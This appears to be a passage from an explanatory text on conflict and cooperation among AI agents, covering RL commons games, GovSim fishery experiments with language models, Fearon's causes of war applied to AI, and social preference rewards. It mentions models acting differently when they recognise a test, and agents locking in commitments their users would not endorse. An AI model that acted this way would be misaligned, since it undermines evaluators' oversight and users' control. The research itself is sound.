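In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor, which value future rewards more, attacked more readily, probably because an attack takes time now and benefits the attacker only later. In the repeated games of the previous section, by contrast, valuing the future gave agents more reason to cooperate. When apples grew back fast enough, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to attack, since one agent could not have collected all the apples alone.

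Wolfpack, the second game, rewards joint action. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is higher if both are close because two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was longer. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. Depending on the settings, the payoff tables were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken.

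Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that extra capacity helps agents learn whichever behaviour is more complex. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table does not show this difference in difficulty, because it treats cooperating and defecting as equally easy to carry out.

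### A stock that the agents can use up

In Gathering, the agents can't damage the apple supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) changed this by making regrowth depend on nearby apples. An empty spot had a 1 percent chance of regrowing an apple at each step if one or two apples were close by, 5 percent with three or four, and 10 percent with more. If there were none nearby, nothing grew there again until the game restarted.

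An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, learning went through three phases:

1. For about 900 episodes, agents wandered, collected what they came across and soon stopped using the beam, because it gained them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful.
2. The agents then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
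3. From about episode 1,500, harvests recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their early level. Agents had learned to remove each other with the beam, and with fewer of them harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back.

The recovery was therefore a result of conflict. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. But the agents also fought more than the group needed. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for every agent to fight. The average return, however, was highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

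Fighting also determined which agents benefited. When only one of twelve agents had a beam, it guarded a small territory and harvested it sustainably while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map. When all had beams and walls made some areas easy to defend, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one area was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

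### Language models at the lake

Agents in these experiments could not talk, and they learned only by trial and error. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave a similar problem to language models that could discuss it. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

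With a full lake, the five agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. Suppose one takes 20. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80, so the group has to limit its next catch to 30 tons instead of 50 to fill the lake again. If they share this cut equally, the greedy agent gains a net 6 tons, each of the others loses 4, and the group as a whole loses 10.

Each model played 15 runs of up to 12 months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 percent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40 percent. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never sustained it that long, and several of these used it up in the first month of every run.

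Many of these collapses look more like mistakes than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch without a group, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most that everyone could take without shrinking the stock, lengthened survival by four months on average. The sentence spared the agents some arithmetic and also gave them a number to agree on, and the result doesn't show which mattered more. Conversation also helped, since groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22 percent more.

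The researchers tested the effect of greed by letting four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months and then adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted to the end fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In some runs, the original group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Newer models still struggle when the lake can barely support them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a GovSim fishery. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out permanently once its catch and savings fell short. Some agents could also write laws for the group and vote on them. Scarcity had a clear effect within the experiment, but the scores are not comparable with those of 2024 because the rules and models differ.

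| State of the lake | No one starved in 12 rounds, without laws | No one starved in 12 rounds, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable catch of 50 for a need of 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking lake, just enough for all if they save early | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking lake, in the end enough for only four | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the middle row, everyone could have survived. Scarcity is not the only possible explanation for the low figure, because agents also need more foresight when the lake is shrinking than when it is constant. The benefit of laws in the top row is also uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

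With the scarcest lake, Rehm found two changes that each raised the share of successful runs from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. One was a reserve of 100 units that the agents could vote to distribute, and all five agents stayed in the group in ten of the eleven runs that succeeded with it. The other was extended reasoning, which let the models think at length before deciding. In all eleven runs that succeeded with extended reasoning, the agents had made the group smaller. Perolat and colleagues' game recovered in a similar way, with fewer harvesters putting less pressure on the apples, although here the agents removed members by vote.

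### Crowding a fixed capacity

A server can fail if everyone uses it at once, even though use does not permanently deplete it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this competitive resource overreach, in which each agent makes a reasonable request for its own task but the combined requests exceed the limit.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied it with seven agents and a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents used six different language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A round worked as follows:

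1. Each model read a list of how many agents had requested access in recent rounds and predicted the next number.
2. A program outside the agents used the prediction to calculate the probability that requests would stay within capacity.
3. An adjustable number, the agent's disposition, determined how far the agent followed this forecast or did the opposite.
4. A weighted coin flip decided whether the agent requested access.

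If the requests stayed within capacity, each agent that made a request scored a point and the others lost a point. If they exceeded it, the scoring was reversed.

Johnson compared five populations, from independent coin flippers to different models that adjusted their dispositions and formed groups. Below about half a place per agent, the coin flippers overloaded the resource less than the more sophisticated populations did. Above that point, populations of different models that adapted had almost no overloads. Agents that formed groups typically split into groups of three, three and one. The groups reduced overloads when capacity was low, by limiting how many agents acted together, but made overloads slightly more common when capacity was high.

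When the resource had room for only one agent, the group-forming population overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet agents disposed to follow their forecasts won 84.2 percent of the time. Johnson describes this as individual profit amid collective failure, but the agents profited mostly by staying away from a resource that no one could use, since the points in an overload go to those that hold back. An agent that never requested access would have won even more often, because it would have scored in every overloaded round.

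Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations run identical, cheap software in all of them, and invest in diverse, adaptive agents if it has five stations. The experiment is weak evidence for this advice. It is a congestion game in which agents can't attack, steal or bargain, and its small models only predicted a number. Johnson also wrote the rules for forming groups into the program, and says it is an open question whether agents would form similar groups by themselves. The coin flippers that did best under scarcity contained no language model. They requested access with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, and the other agents never saw either figure. Unused capacity is also a failure, and when capacity was high, the group-forming agents averaged only three or four requests, so they avoided overload partly by leaving places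 empty.

Using larger models has not prevented overloads. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with groups of three or four agents. Overloads occurred in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8 percent with smaller ones. If the agents had decided by coin flip, the rate would have been 26 to 31 percent. The comparison did not control for every other difference between the larger and smaller models.

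*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides more recent evidence, with models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had one job to finish and chose between two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained in the last round, and server A could process six and server B two. When the agents saw a record showing that A had recovered from a failure, all nine Haiku agents chose A in all 24 runs, so B went unused and six jobs were finished instead of a possible eight.

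This is not a conflict trap, because any agent at A could have gained by switching alone. With eight others at A, an agent had a two-thirds chance of success there but would have been certain to succeed at B. The agents had the same information and reasoned in the same way, so they had no basis for deciding which of them should switch. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number, with no instructions for using it. In two models, groups whose members had different numbers spread out more and finished more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number.

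*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar remedy. Its agents have different public roles, and each works out from the shared situation what part its role should take. In a GovSim test without communication, this raised the total gain to 400, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict each other. Both figures come from the method's developers.

### The argument from abundance

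If scarcity starts fights, growth might prevent them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues this in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay about people, firms and states as they decide how to deal with advanced AI. His argument has five steps:

1. Dividing a fixed quantity is zero-sum, so rivals have reason to fight over it.
2. Extra resources matter less the more one has. As a simple model, each doubling is worth the same, which makes value the logarithm of resources.
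3. AI could multiply total resources, perhaps a thousandfold, soon enough to affect decisions today. At the historical growth rate of about 3.5 percent a year, this would take two centuries.
4. Seen from today, getting a good share of that growth is then worth far more than getting 90 percent of it instead of half.
5. Grabbing for 90 percent invites opposition and could ruin the growth for everyone. Actors who understand this in advance should prefer a division that others accept as reasonably fair.

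An example shows how much the conclusion depends on the last step. Two actors start with half a unit each. After the total grows, they can share it equally, or one can fight for 90 percent of it. The table shows how likely a win must be before fighting has a higher expected value than sharing.

| Value of resources and result of losing | Total grows 1.5 times | Total grows 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
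| Logarithmic; a lost fight prevents all growth | 41% | 92% |
| Logarithmic; the loser gets 10% of the larger total | 73% | 73% |
| Proportional; a lost fight prevents all growth | 29% | 56% |

The top row supports Drexler: an actor that would fight with a 41 percent chance of winning when growth is modest needs a 92 percent chance when growth is huge. In the middle row, growth makes no difference, because on a logarithmic scale moving from half to 90 percent of the total is worth the same however large the total is. Growth then discourages fighting only if fighting puts the growth itself at risk. Drexler acknowledges this property in a note, but replies that real people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall. That is plausible for people, whose needs have limits, but it need not hold for an AI agent whose goal is to maximise profit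 or save as many lives as possible. Such an agent may value every unit equally, as in the bottom row, and would then fight at odds only slightly better than even.

Growth also does not make every good more plentiful. Only one firm can be the market leader, and if two agents each want to be richer than the other, doubling everyone's wealth does not resolve their dispute. Drexler concedes that status limits the argument, though he thinks high living standards for all would soften the effect. He considers the desire for power over others a more serious problem.

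Distrust during the transition is another difficulty. In the Stag Hunt, an agent should hunt stag only if the chance that its partner will too is at least 75 percent. If the reward for a joint hunt rises from 4 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, a 0.3 percent chance is enough, so abundance can make trust much easier. But new technology may also make misplaced trust more dangerous. If an agent that hunts stag alone loses 3,000 instead of getting 0, the threshold returns to about 75 percent. Drexler asserts that actors with unequal resources can still make themselves secure through defence, but he leaves the argument for this out of his essay.

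The argument also depends on both sides receiving a share of the growth. Someone has to own the machines that produce it, and an owner who can keep others out may not need to share. In Perolat and colleagues' game, the agents that held the best territory kept most of the apples. GovSim gives all its agents the same right to fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a version, SovSim, in which one agent may take everything left in the pool. Agents then have reason to fight over who holds that right, which becomes more valuable as the pool grows. Even when all sides would gain greatly from a deal, they can fail to agree on its terms.

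## Whether more capable agents would avoid conflict unaided

In every conflict trap so far, the agents waste something that they could have shared. One might expect agents to stop doing this once they are capable enough to notice. The problem would then shrink as AI improves, and nobody would have to design anything special. The argument for this view has five premises:

1. Conflict uses up resources that the agents value.
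2. There is therefore some deal that all of them prefer to conflict.
3. Capable agents will find such a deal.
4. They can make it binding, so that nobody breaks it later.
5. If several deals would do, they will agree on one.

The case is strongest for systems far more able than people. People sometimes fight out of pride or because they misjudge the costs, and leaders who start wars often leave others to pay for them. An AI agent need not share these faults. It could also compare millions of possible deals, and perhaps show a rival its code to prove what it will do. Allan Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.)

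The main objections come from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two states would fight even if their leaders were rational and bore the costs of war. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked the same question about advanced AI in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Their post is part of a sequence that gives four causes of conflict: private information, inability to commit, miscoordination, and preferences that favour conflict.

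### Why a deal almost always exists

In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't, they can fight, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. If each side is equally likely to win, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each on average. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting.

The same holds when the chances are uneven. If A wins with probability *p*, fighting is worth 100*p* − 20 to A and 100(1 − *p*) − 20 to B. These values always add up to $60, so $40 is left over to make peace attractive to both, with the stronger side getting a larger share.

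The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks indivisible prizes rarely explain a war, because the sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A lottery also suits an agent that has no use for half the prize, since a coin toss gives it the same chance of winning as an even fight and saves the $20.

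Premise 1 fails if the agents want each other to lose. Suppose each side counts every dollar its rival gets as a 50-cent loss. Fighting is then worth $30 − $15 = $15 to each, and a side prefers a split only if it gets more than about $43. The range of acceptable shares shrinks from $30–70 to about $43–57. If each side counts a rival's dollar as a full dollar lost, no split is better for both than fighting.

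When only one side is spiteful, a deal is still possible, and the spiteful side can hold out for more. A designer might therefore gain by building a spiteful agent, as long as the other side's designer doesn't do the same.

### Private information

Even if a deal exists, the agents may not find it. If each side in Fearon's example is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split satisfies both. That looks like a mistake, since they can't both be right, but two sides can also reject every split while reasoning correctly if each knows something the other doesn't.

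Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A strong side always beats a weak one, and two sides of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning.

| Own strength | Chance against a strong rival | Chance against a weak rival | Estimated chance of winning | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 100% | 75% | $55 |
| Weak | 0% | 50% | 25% | $5 |

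When two strong sides meet, each wants at least $55, so no split of the $100 satisfies both, and they fight. Their real chances of winning are even, which makes the fight worth only $30 to each, and both would have been better off with $50. This happens a quarter of the time. In all other meetings, there is a split that both would accept.

If a fight costs each side $20, the two estimates must add up to more than 140 percent to rule out every deal, but if it costs each side only $5, anything over 110 percent is enough. A much smaller disagreement can therefore lead to a fight when fighting is cheap.

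A strong side could try to avoid a fight by announcing its strength, but a weak side has reason to make the same announcement. A strong rival that knows its opponent is weak values fighting at $80 and will leave the opponent at most $20, but it will accept an even split if it believes the opponent is strong.

An arbiter who relies on the two sides' claims can't solve this. Suppose the arbiter splits the money equally when the claims match, and otherwise gives *s* dollars to the side that claims to be strong. A strong side then gets (50 + *s*)/2 on average, which beats fighting only if *s* is above 60. But a weak side gains by lying whenever *s* is above 50, because it gets 50 instead of 100 − *s* against a strong rival, and *s* instead of 50 against a weak one. So any *s* large enough to keep strong sides from fighting also gives weak sides a reason to lie.

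Fearon finds the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it was willing to fight.

A side that could prove its strength may also choose not to, because the proof could weaken its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had much better intelligence and a plan of attack, but revealing the plan could have spoiled it. An AI agent whose advantage depends on a flaw in its rival's software has a similar problem, because proving the flaw exists helps the rival fix it.

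Two sides may fight even when they agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose A and B are in dispute over $100, and both know that the chances are even and that fighting would cost A $20. Fighting would cost B $20 with probability three quarters and $5 with probability one quarter, and only B knows which. If A offers $45, B always accepts and A keeps $55. If A offers $30, B accepts only when its cost is $20, so A averages 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = $60. A does better on average with the lower offer, which leads to a fight one time in four. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, in which a state that offers more is less likely to face war but keeps less for itself.

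Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this account to a conflict between AI systems and people. He expects the two sides to disagree about their chances, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no record of such wars to learn from. A score on a multiple-choice test, for instance, doesn't translate into a probability of victory. He also thinks the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. Two AI agents would also find capabilities hard to measure, but copies of one model would probably analyse evidence in much the same way.

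### Deals that one side would later break

Premise 4 can fail even when the sides agree about all the facts. Suppose there is $100 to divide in each of two rounds. A fight in the first round settles both rounds, and as before, any fight costs each side $20. B has a 70 percent chance of winning a fight in the first round, but A is growing stronger, and B's chance will fall to 10 percent by the second.

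Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120 to B and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = $40 to A. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gave B between $120 and $160 over the two rounds. But A can give B at most $100 in the first round, so it would have to leave B at least $20 in the second. By then, fighting would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −$10 to B, so A would have no reason to leave it anything. B can foresee this and attacks in the first round because, as Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it would later have to accept.

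A large advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If the side that attacks first wins 75 percent of the time, attacking first is worth $55 to each side, and again no split of $100 gives both that much. The patient learners described earlier cooperated because a defector would lose in later rounds, but here the victim may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace entirely, but he thinks they make other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

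Goldstein expects shifts in power to be a serious problem with AI, because capabilities can jump unpredictably and AI systems may help improve their successors. The terms of a deal can also change the balance of power. If two parties bargain over whether an AI system may improve itself, even limited permission makes the system somewhat stronger in the next negotiation.

Two firms' purchasing agents can usually rely on a contract because a court can enforce it, whereas the states in Fearon's account have no court above them and would have to rely on trust. The commitment problem is harder to solve where courts can't help, for example if an agent can seize something before anyone identifies the agent's owner.

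### Agreeing on which deal

Even agents that know all the facts and can bind themselves still have to choose a split. In Fearon's example, each side does better than fighting with any share between $30 and $70, but they want different ones. If each commits itself to accepting no less than $60, they will fight over money that they could have divided. The situation resembles Chicken, with both drivers having locked their steering wheels. (Which split is fair is a matter for a later section.)

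Fearon doubts that miscoordination alone causes wars. In a case like the Stag Hunt, where each state would attack only if it expected the other to, he thinks the two could easily agree on peace by talking. His argument is weaker when the sides are dividing something, because each can also use talk to press for a larger share.

Goldstein is more worried, and his example is also a Stag Hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit a war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3, so a side should hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies often settle on limits such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons without negotiating. Goldstein argues that AI systems and people may lack such limits in common, because an AI system may have no territory, cities or civilians.

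### Whether AI could disclose and commit better

Advanced AI agents might be much better than states at proving what they know and binding themselves to a deal. If two strong sides could prove their strength, each would value fighting at $30, so they could settle for $50 each. In their sequence, Clifton and colleagues accept that agents skilled enough at disclosure and commitment would avoid some kinds of conflict, but they name two barriers.

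The first barrier is early strategic pressure. If several groups develop powerful AI at around the same time, adopting tools for cooperation may be risky. For example, a developer that opens its system to inspection might reveal weaknesses or fall behind while it waits for others to do the same. The second barrier is computational. To rely on a rival's commitment, an agent may have to work out what a very complicated program will do in new situations, which may not be feasible.

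The optimistic argument therefore depends on timing, because AI agents could do each other serious damage before they become excellent at avoiding conflict, even if they eventually do. Better disclosure and commitment would also not be enough to prevent miscoordination or stop agents that prefer conflict.

### Conflicts that the users would reject

Most users don't want a costly fight, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that aligning each agent with what its user intends is not enough to prevent "unendorsed" conflict. Such conflict results from decisions that none of the users would approve after proper reflection.

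For example, a firm might tell its agent to bargain hard over a joint profit of $100. To gain leverage, the agent binds itself to refuse anything below $60, and the other firm's agent does the same. The deal collapses, although both firms would have been happy with $50 each. Each agent was trying to do what its firm wanted. It could have asked the firm before committing, but there may not be time for that, and a commitment only gives leverage if the firm can't withdraw it afterwards.

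The sequence describes three ways something similar could happen on a larger scale. Developers might lock in a design that can't solve the problems of information and commitment. AI systems might unintentionally corrupt the preferences of the people they are supposed to serve. Or a catastrophe might leave people unable to correct a system that has misunderstood what they want.

### What reasoning does to language models

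These arguments are mostly about future systems. Experiments with language models can test the narrower question of whether models that reason more also cooperate more when no special rules encourage it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers with versions that reason at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times.

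In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two players start with 100 points each and can keep them or give them to the other, who receives double. Divided by 100, the payoffs are the same as in the standard table. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and can keep them or put them into a pot. The pot doubles, and all four share it equally. Each player who contributes raises the group's total by 100 points but ends up 50 points worse off than if they had kept their points.

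| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation without / with | Public goods: cooperation without / with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every row, but by very different amounts. Claude with extended thinking cooperated far more than DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning, so the developer's training also mattered a great deal.

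Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps before deciding. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58 percent.

They then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of o1 players. These figures appear to be each group's total gain, out of a possible 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o then reduced its contributions, and in groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50 percent. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

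These results don't show that reasoning made the models worse players. In a single round, defecting is the better choice for an agent that cares only about its own score. The reasoning models were less generous, but they did not pass up a deal they could have made binding. The ten-round result is more troubling because everyone ended up with less. But Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat, so the models had little basis for planning ahead.

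In the step-by-step test, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so part of the drop may come from the model following a goal it had added. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, while the more recent models in CoopEval defected with or without extended reasoning.

GT-HarmBench, a 2026 benchmark, puts such games into stories about high-stakes decisions. It contains 2,009 scenarios from a database of AI risks, such as arms races and election manipulation, each matched to one of six two-player games. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices. They did so in 80 percent of the Chicken scenarios but only 44 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

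The developers compare this 44 percent, which is how often both players cooperated, with human cooperation rates of 40 to 60 percent. If the human figures are for individuals, as is usual, two people choosing independently would both cooperate only 16 to 36 percent of the time, so the models may have done better than the comparison suggests. Playing against a copy also makes matching choices more likely.

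When a scenario's wording included explicit payoffs, the models reached a Nash equilibrium more often and the best total outcome less often. Telling them about a contract, a mediator or side payments raised the share of best outcomes by 14 to 18 percentage points. The prompt only described these arrangements, so the result doesn't show how the models would behave if someone enforced a contract.

### Unable, unwilling or obedient

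A model may fail to cooperate because it can't work out how, because it is inclined not to, or because someone told it to be selfish. In the fishing game described earlier, the models that overfished even when fishing alone probably couldn't work out how to avoid it, while the newcomer told to maximise its own profit was following its instruction. Li and Shirado gave their models no such instruction, and the games were simple, so their results are better evidence that models can be inclined not to cooperate.

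This distinction matters for the optimistic argument because only inability should go away as models become more capable. A more capable model with a selfish instruction may just follow it more effectively. To tell the cases apart, a researcher could ask the model before it plays which outcome is best for the group, then run the game again with a different instruction.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more tests of this kind are unlikely to help much. We can't infer from simple games how agents will behave in complicated settings, and models have probably seen the famous games in training. Small changes in wording can change the result, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Current agents are also not very good at pursuing goals, so a model may cooperate only because it hasn't worked out how to exploit its partner.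 Such cooperation could give false reassurance about later, more strategic models.

If a model's choice depends on the wording of a prompt, a low cooperation rate is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a real negotiation, just as a high rate is.

The Foundation proposes to study the properties of agents separately, asking how each one affects what happens between agents and how far a given agent has it. Candidates include spite, patience, keeping commitments even when it is disadvantageous, judging whether others are trustworthy, and looking for Pareto improvements. Researchers could test each property in many tasks, so that the results depend less on one story or set of payoffs. Some of those tasks might also be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

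The Foundation acknowledges that researchers using this approach may leave out an important property or define it badly. Simulated conflicts would therefore still be useful for checking predictions. For example, suppose separate tests showed that two agents each count a dollar gained by the other as a 50-cent loss to themselves. With Fearon's numbers, the prediction would be that the agent offered $40 of the $100 refuses, although a purely self-interested agent would accept.

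## Giving agents a stake in one another's payoff

Two agents will accept a wider range of deals if they care about each other's payoffs, and a narrower range if they are spiteful. In Fearon's example, suppose each side counts every dollar its rival gets as a 50-cent gain. An even fight is then worth $45 to each side, $30 from its own payoff and $15 from its rival's. A peaceful split of the $100 is worth at least $50 to each side, even if that side gets none of the money, so both prefer any split to fighting. A designer can therefore try to prevent conflict by changing what the agents want, without changing the rules of the game.

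The simplest method is a prosocial reward, which is an agent's own payoff plus a weight *w* times the other agent's payoff. In larger groups, *w* usually applies to the average payoff of the others. An agent with a weight of 0 is self-interested, and two agents with weights of 1 have the shared reward described earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. This changes the agent's prosocial reward by 2*w* − 1, so cooperating is the better move once *w* exceeds one half. If both agents have such a weight, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

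Concern also makes cooperation easier in the Stag Hunt. Hunting stag is the better choice if the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/(4 + 4*w*). This threshold is 75 percent for a selfish agent, 50 percent at *w* = 0.5 and 37.5 percent at *w* = 1.

However, the weight changes only the agent's choices, and its owner still receives the original payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with *w* above one half cooperates even with a selfish partner, so it earns 0 and the partner earns 3. If *w* is 1, the agent values this outcome at 3 and mutual defection at 2, so it has no reason to switch to defecting.

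### Four kinds of social motive

An altruistic agent gains whenever another agent's payoff rises. The prosocial reward is altruism with a fixed weight.

Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, uses an angle φ to express how much an agent values others' payoffs relative to its own. The agent's reward is cos φ times its own payoff plus sin φ times the others' average. At 0 degrees the agent is selfish, and at 45 degrees it weights both equally. This reward gives the agent the same preferences as a prosocial reward with *w* = tan φ, so cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires an angle above about 27 degrees.

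An inequity-averse agent cares about differences between payoffs. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in economic experiments. In a group of *N* agents, agent *i* with payoff *r*ᵢ has the utility

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other agents *j*. The weight α sets how much the agent dislikes being behind, which resembles envy, and β sets how much it dislikes being ahead, which resembles guilt.

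The table shows how the Prisoner's Dilemma looks to an altruist with *w* = 1 and to an inequity-averse agent with α = 1/3 and β = 2/3.

| Own move, partner's move | Own payoff | Value to the altruist | Value to the inequity-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The altruist does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, whereas the inequity-averse agent wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector. Guilt removes greed once β is above one third, but fear remains, and envy adds to it. The inequity-averse agent therefore faces a kind of Stag Hunt, in which it should cooperate only if its partner is more than two-thirds likely to do so. It is harder to exploit than the altruist, but two such agents can still get stuck in mutual defection.

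In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced a social influence reward, which an agent earns by having a causal effect on what others do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that this reward treats influence as the goal, not as a measure of how well the others are doing. The reward can improve coordination, but an agent could in principle earn it by obstructing others as well as by helping them.

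### Guilt and envy in Clean Up and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) applied Fehr and Schmidt's formula to reinforcement learning in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Agents in a longer game receive rewards at different times, so one that has just eaten an apple may not be ahead overall. Each agent therefore compared running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less.

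The researchers trained groups of five agents in early versions of two games described earlier: Clean Up, where cleaning the river earns an agent nothing, and Commons Harvest, then called Harvest. The agents could also fine each other, which lowered the issuer's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Ordinary independent learners failed to cooperate in either game.

Guilt worked best in Clean Up, where groups settled on two members who consistently cleaned. Envy didn't help there, because fining a free-rider doesn't clean the river. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others when they took too many apples. The apples lasted, but the group lost a large part of their value to fines.

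Hughes and colleagues then delayed the guilt and envy signals, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the preferences work partly by giving agents early feedback. A selfish learner has to connect today's overharvesting with a shortage much later, whereas an inequity-averse one is penalized immediately. The researchers also concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it.

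### Combining preferences, and guessing at others' rewards

Altruism can raise a group's total while leaving one member with all the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combined it with a preference for equality. Their utility for two agents is

*u* = (α*r*₁^ρ + (1 − α)*r*₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *r*₁ is the agent's own return, *r*₂ is its partner's, and α is now the weight on its own. If ρ is 1, this is a plain weighted average. Lower values of ρ reduce the value of unequal outcomes. With equal weights, for example, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 at ρ = 1 and 4 at ρ = 0.5, while two returns of 5 are worth 5 in both cases. The agents apply the formula to future returns, so one that is cleaning now gets credit for apples that will grow later.

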